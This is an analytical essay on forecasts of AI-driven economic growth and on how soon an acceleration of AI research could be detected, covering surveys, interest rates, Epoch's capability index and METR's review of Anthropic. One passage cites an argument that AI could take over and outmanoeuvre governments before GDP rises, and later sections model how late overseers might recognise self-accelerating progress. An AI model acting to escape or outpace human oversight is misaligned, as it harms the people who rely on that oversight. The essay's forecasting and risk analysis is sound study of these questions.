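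Only 10% of the researchers contacted for the latest survey replied, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a more general worry that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

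Respondents might also have read "dramatically" differently, one as threefold and another as tenfold. Because the question is about technology, even a tenfold speedup would not necessarily mean explosive growth in output.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked another 299 researchers about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. That fits the other answers reasonably well, since five years lies between two and thirty. A third group gave a median probability of only 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Researchers apparently thought technological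 progress could speed up without vastly superhuman machines.

### Economists and AI experts on output

Surveys about output give much lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for American output to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

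A small chance of an extreme outcome can have little effect on a median forecast. Someone who sees a 14% chance of 30% growth, and otherwise expects 2.3%, has a median forecast of about 2.3% but an average of 6.2%. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked what would happen under three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The 69 economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year, while the experts as a whole expected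 about 4%.

Economists were much less certain about growth in this scenario than about growth in general. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 under the scenario ran from 1% to 7%. If we treat that interval as one person's belief, it implies a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, so the chance that it happens and growth exceeds 7% is 1.4%. Even 7% growth is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

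Davidson, by contrast, estimated a 60% chance of explosive growth this century if AI can do any remote job. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about one half if AI can do nearly all work. These forecasts run to 2100 instead of 2050, and AI that surpasses people at most tasks may still leave bottlenecks. But these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

Economists' employment forecasts help to explain why they did not expect explosive growth. Under the rapid scenario, they expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025, and attributed only half of the fall to AI. They evidently imagined an economy that still needed most of its workers. In models with explosive growth, AI workers eventually do so much that the number of human workers hardly matters.

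Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and data centres and power plants take years to build. These delays are a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050. Some economists also pointed to an ageing population and lower immigration, which should matter less if AI can supply workers. Others noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. A few thought the rapid scenario might lower growth, because people would stop working or society would break down.

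The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, because it is unclear whether it would include production in outer space.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, whose median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Electricity would surely qualify, yet American growth did not speed up lastingly while factories and homes were getting electricity. An expert can therefore expect AI to be that important without expecting explosive growth.

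Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The institute originally reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains that it had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still have answered 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid" mistakenly.

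### Published forecasts from 0.1% to 30%

The economist Tom Cunningham collected many of the published growth forecasts in one table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts made since the release of ChatGPT range from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year over the next decade.

The table below combines entries from Cunningham's list with forecasts that Karger and colleagues cite. It also includes statements from OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

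| Forecaster | What the figure measures | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Extra TFP growth | 0.07 points |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | Extra output growth to 2035 | About 0.15 points |
| OECD | Extra growth in output per worker | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Extra growth | 1.5 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Extra growth | 2.8 points |
| Amodei | Total output growth | 10–15% |
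| Korinek | Productivity growth after human-level AI | Over 18% |
| Aschenbrenner | Total output growth | 30% or more |

Forecasts differ partly because they use different measures and partly because some are worded vaguely. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop interprets as growth of 100% a year. The phrase could also mean one doubling over the decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year, or two, which would take about 15%.

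Most of the difference must have other causes. Cunningham thinks it is mainly disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the probabilities each expert gave to the scenarios from the growth the expert expected in each one. They found that differences in expected growth within the scenarios accounted for most of the disagreement about the long run.

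For example, suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall forecast. Keeping the probability at 14% but expecting 30% growth in that scenario adds 3.7 points.

Cunningham could still be right about the published forecasts, because Acemoglu started from what AI could do at the time, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner have far more capable systems in mind. Karger and colleagues removed much of that difference by giving everyone the same descriptions of AI. Participants still disagreed about how quickly firms would adopt the technology and which bottlenecks would matter. Economists and AI insiders could therefore come to agree on the pace of AI progress and still expect very different growth.

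### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so they may think about their expectations more carefully than survey respondents do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect explosive growth soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. They would rather spend more today, borrowing if necessary. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up.

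A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γ·g

Here r is the real interest rate (not the returns to research), ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1.7% implies an interest rate of 2.7%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of about 27%, continuously compounded.

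Interest rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they would have no future use for their savings. Low rates are therefore evidence against both explosive growth and human extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that, in past data, real rates tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. Since long-term rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within thirty years.

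Yields on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds rose from roughly 1.6% at the end of 2022 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but heavy government borrowing and tighter central bank policy could also explain it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect explosive growth.

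To see how much probability of explosive growth is compatible with a rate of 2.5%, we can consider a bond that pays out only after thirty years. In the ordinary case, consumption grows by 1.7% a year for all thirty years. In the explosive case, it grows by 1.7% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives the following rates.

| Probability of the explosive case | 30-year real interest rate |
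|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the rate by only 0.3 points, because buyers value the bond mainly for what it will be worth to them if growth stays ordinary. Nobody knows ρ and γ well enough to detect such a small difference. Doubling γ to 2 would raise the rate to 4.4% even with no chance of explosive growth. Current rates are hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of explosive growth within thirty years, but we can't use them to tell a 10% chance from none.

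There are also doubts about the theory itself, which assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, workers who feared for their jobs would save more, which would lower interest rates. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of American wealth by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. People might also save more if they expected AI to create things worth waiting for, such as treatments that greatly extend life.

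Investors could also be wrong. A trader who is sure of this can bet on higher interest rates, but may have to wait decades to be proved right and could run out of money first. Few funds make bets that long, so a minority with strong views about AI may have little effect on the price of a 30-year bond.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Several of these groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

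The AI Impacts surveys also seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, fine-tune a language model by itself and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. AI had arguably done all three by 2026. The forecast date for HLMI also moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences and journals the second time, but the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely reason for most of the change.

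Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, begun in April 2026, that asked for forecasts of the longest software tasks AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. At the time, the best system could complete tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every 216 days. METR's 50% task horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, has doubled faster than that on average since 2019.

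This record provides much less evidence about growth. The AI Impacts question about a tenfold speedup is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, so nobody can check the answers until it does. American output grew by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, as most economists expected, but few of those who predict explosive growth thought it would begin that soon.

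## How soon an acceleration could be recognised

Explosive growth in output would be easy to recognise. At 30% a year, output rises by 6.8% in a single quarter, more than ten times the usual US figure. The US government publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends. But output may be one of the last things to change, and governments and companies would want to know about an acceleration while it was still small.

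### Why output responds late

Small changes in growth are hard to see in economic statistics. The first estimates are rough because they come out before much of the data arrives. The first official figure for the last quarter of 2008 showed American output falling at an annual rate of 3.8%, and later revisions more than doubled the fall. An error of that size could hide a doubling of growth from 2.5% to 5%, but not a rise to 30%.

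Growth also varies from year to year without any acceleration. Suppose productivity growth normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If AI added 1.5 points a year, as Goldman Sachs expects, the average would stand out from ordinary variation at the 5% level after about three years. An increase of half a point would take about 24 years to stand out, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take over a thousand.

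Even a clear rise in growth would not show that AI had caused it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, to about 3% a year, and economists were still arguing in 2000 about how much of the rise was due to computers. American output grew at an ordinary rate from 2023 to 2025, so AI has probably not had a large effect so far, but the growth figures don't show whether it has had a small effect or none.

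GDP can also miss improvements in AI itself. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on AI subscriptions, and the subscriptions become twice as useful in a year at the same price. This adds about 0.75 percentage points to growth if statisticians treat it as a halving of the price, but nothing if they only compare subscription prices. Research inside AI companies is even less visible, because statisticians value software that a company makes for its own use at what it cost to produce. A laboratory that made twice as much progress on the same budget would not raise measured output until it sold the results.

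Investment has the opposite effect. A data centre counts towards GDP while people are building it, before it has made anyone more productive. Statisticians do subtract the value of imported chips. An early rise in GDP might therefore show only that investors expect AI to be useful.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo makes the more basic objection that AI could take over before GDP accelerates, so a tenfold rise in economic growth is a poor marker of when AI becomes transformative. An AI system that could outmanoeuvre governments would not first have to change how most firms work. The leading country's GDP would give an earlier signal than world GDP, but the same objection applies.

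Kokotajlo's argument also affects Paul Christiano's popular definition of a slow takeoff. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling needs growth of 19% a year. If Kokotajlo is right, people could lose control of events before that doubling starts, so it could come too late to serve as a warning.

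Whether an acceleration would show up early in economic data depends on how soon developers sell what they build. If they sold every improvement immediately, AI companies' revenue would rise early, and economic output would follow as customers found uses for the new systems. Developers have commercial reasons to sell quickly, but they also use their newest models internally before release. During that time, the models can speed up AI research without adding to sales.

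### The break in Epoch's index

An acceleration should show up in test scores sooner than in economic output. The near-doubling of growth in Epoch's Capabilities Index is the best-documented acceleration in AI so far. Epoch dated the change to April 2024 by fitting one straight line to the best scores before a break and another to those after it, much as economic historians look for breaks in productivity.

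Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one. In a later analysis, Epoch AI therefore compared how well several kinds of curve, including one line, two separate lines and a hyperbola, predicted data left out of the fit. It used four measures of AI capability, three of which sped up: the index, METR's task horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Two separate lines gave the best predictions across those three.

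The acceleration therefore looks fairly secure, but its date and size are less certain. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's task horizon sped up by only 40%. This happened in October 2024, six months after the index accelerated. Epoch says the index's acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first well-known example, until September 2024. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The acceleration also appears in data from 2023 onwards, which partly answers this concern. However, the three measures are not fully independent, because many of the same models appear in all of them and a change in how developers train for tests could affect them all.

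The break also took a long time to confirm. Epoch's data include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, 19 months after the break. It scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. A year after growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the best model is only 7 points above the old trend, which is about the width of that range. Several later models therefore have to score above the old trend before anyone can be confident that it has changed.

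A single break in the trend is also weak evidence that AI research is speeding itself up. Two straight lines describe one change from a steady pace to a faster steady one, whereas a self-reinforcing process would keep accelerating. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

### A jump in level or a faster rate

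In spring 2026 some observers thought a second acceleration had begun at Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced the much more capable Mythos two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd judged it too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep doing.

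Anthropic reported that AI was taking over a rapidly growing share of its research and development, but in September the company had still found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, the threshold in its safety policy. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that month that capability had risen without progress speeding up. On this reading, Mythos was a one-time jump, after which improvement continued at its old pace.

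A one-time jump in progress and a faster rate of progress are hard to tell apart at first. The table shows points gained on an index by a company whose models normally improve by 15 points a year.

| Months since the change | Old rate | One jump of 15 points, then the old rate | Twice the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 24 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

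The last two columns are equal after a year. Six months later they differ by 7.5 points, again about the width of the uncertainty in one model's score. An observer would need several models from the second year to choose between the two explanations, unless scores from the first year were frequent and precise.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence against Naam's reading in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

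METR had scores for unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, points out that Naam's explanation could fit the released models but does not fit once the unreleased ones are included. Estimates of the speed-up rose as newer models entered the data. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put it at 1.5 times or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

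The best released models from all companies show no such change. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, scores on Epoch's index rose at close to the average pace since 2024. Anthropic may have sped up while the industry's best released models did not, or the gains may not have reached released models yet.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI multiplied that rate by about 1.6.

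Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why METR's estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving less on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The evidence METR found most informative might settle some of these doubts, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help other developers go faster.

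Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

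Whether Anthropic has crossed its twofold threshold is therefore still uncertain. Treating the confidence interval as a range of belief gives roughly a 40% chance that the speed-up on the index is above 2. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

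METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In that case, a team with unusually good access recognised the change almost four months late. Outside observers, who had only the released models, were still debating whether the rate had changed at all. Some well-informed forecasters were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

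### Looking for the change in researchers' work

Researchers' productivity should give an earlier signal, because it has to rise several-fold before overall progress doubles. Cotra estimates this rise by working backwards from METR's result. Computing power supplies part of AI progress and was not growing faster, so software had to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in software research, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

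By the same reasoning, if software supplies half of progress, doubling researchers' speed would raise the overall rate of progress by only about 20%, which would be very hard to detect in test scores. Quadrupling their speed would raise it by 50%. These figures assume that researchers do everything faster. Hiring more researchers would have a smaller effect.

Researchers' productivity is difficult to measure. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered quickly, and people are poor judges of how much faster they work with AI. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, and for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate a great deal before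 AI automated all of it.

Records of work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, calculated from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line of code was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI may write longer programs for the same task, in which case counting lines would exaggerate the gain.

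Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it says it has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. One year of data at roughly twice the old rate isn't enough to tell whether the rate will keep rising.

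### A range of dates in place of one

Even someone who knew that AI research was accelerating itself could not predict an exact date if discoveries came at random. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' equation and central estimates but replace smooth progress with separate improvements. Each improvement raises software quality by the same percentage and makes the next one arrive sooner on average. If every improvement is 10%, for example, the first takes about 19 days on average, and each later one arrives at a rate 3.8% higher than the one before.

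In this model, chance affects when software quality becomes infinite but not whether it does, which still depends on whether the returns to research are above 1. If each improvement doubles the quality of software, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, but the middle 90% of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months. Smaller improvements make the date more predictable because good and bad luck average out.

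As the date approaches, the uncertainty in the forecast shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left, because after each improvement the process starts again from a higher level with all the waiting times shortened by the same factor. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected time left. It is 3.7 months when ten months remain on average, and about 11 days when one month remains.

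Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity date. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example, the doubling time is 4.5 months on the first day of full automation, so the government would have to start before AI was doing all the research.

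These calculations assume that the returns to research are known. Li and colleagues also draw r at random from an illustrative distribution that matches the published range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait is about 17 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 give extremely long waits.

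If there is a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, there is no singularity date, which supports Ord's argument about the time each round takes. Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software at 100 times its starting quality would reach about 10,000 times the starting quality after one such period and 100 million times after two.

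### How many improvements an ideal observer needs

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish this kind of acceleration from steady progress. The observer records the waiting time before each improvement. Under steady progress, improvements always arrive at the same average rate. Under acceleration, each one multiplies the rate by e^ℓ, where

ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1 + h)

and h is the size of an improvement. For 10% improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372.

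The first few waiting times reveal almost nothing, because the two rates are still nearly equal. After k improvements they differ by a factor of e^(kℓ), and the next waiting time adds roughly (kℓ)² to the evidence. The total after n improvements is about ℓ²n³/3. To keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed acceleration at a chosen level, this total has to reach 4z², where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of each error. Solving for n gives

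n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

The first factor is (12 × 2.706)^(1/3), or 3.19, and the second is 0.0372^(−2/3), or 8.98. Their product is 28.6, so the observer needs 29 improvements. On average the 29th arrives after 11.2 months, when 5.8 of the expected 17.0 months remain. By then, improvements are arriving 2.9 times as fast as at the start, and software is about 16 times as good.

The formula is most accurate for small improvements, so the last row of the table is only approximate.

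| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 29 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 8 | 16.8 | 2.2 |

An observer therefore gets much more warning if progress comes from many small improvements than if it comes from a few large ones. In the 10% case, the arrival rate has doubled after about 8.6 months, so an observer who waits for statistical confidence would recognise a twofold acceleration two to three months late.

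Real observers would usually do worse than the one Li and colleagues describe, who knows the original rate of progress and sees every improvement when it happens. That observer also knows when any acceleration would have started and exactly how strong it would be, and makes a single decision after a fixed number of improvements. Someone who checked repeatedly would need a stricter test to avoid false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that would be 46 improvements, which would take 13.9 months on average and leave only three months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

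Outsiders see releases of AI systems, each of which combines many improvements, and published results that may turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased system, and three were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. An investigator with access to a company can partly make up for these limitations with evidence that the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and interviews with researchers.
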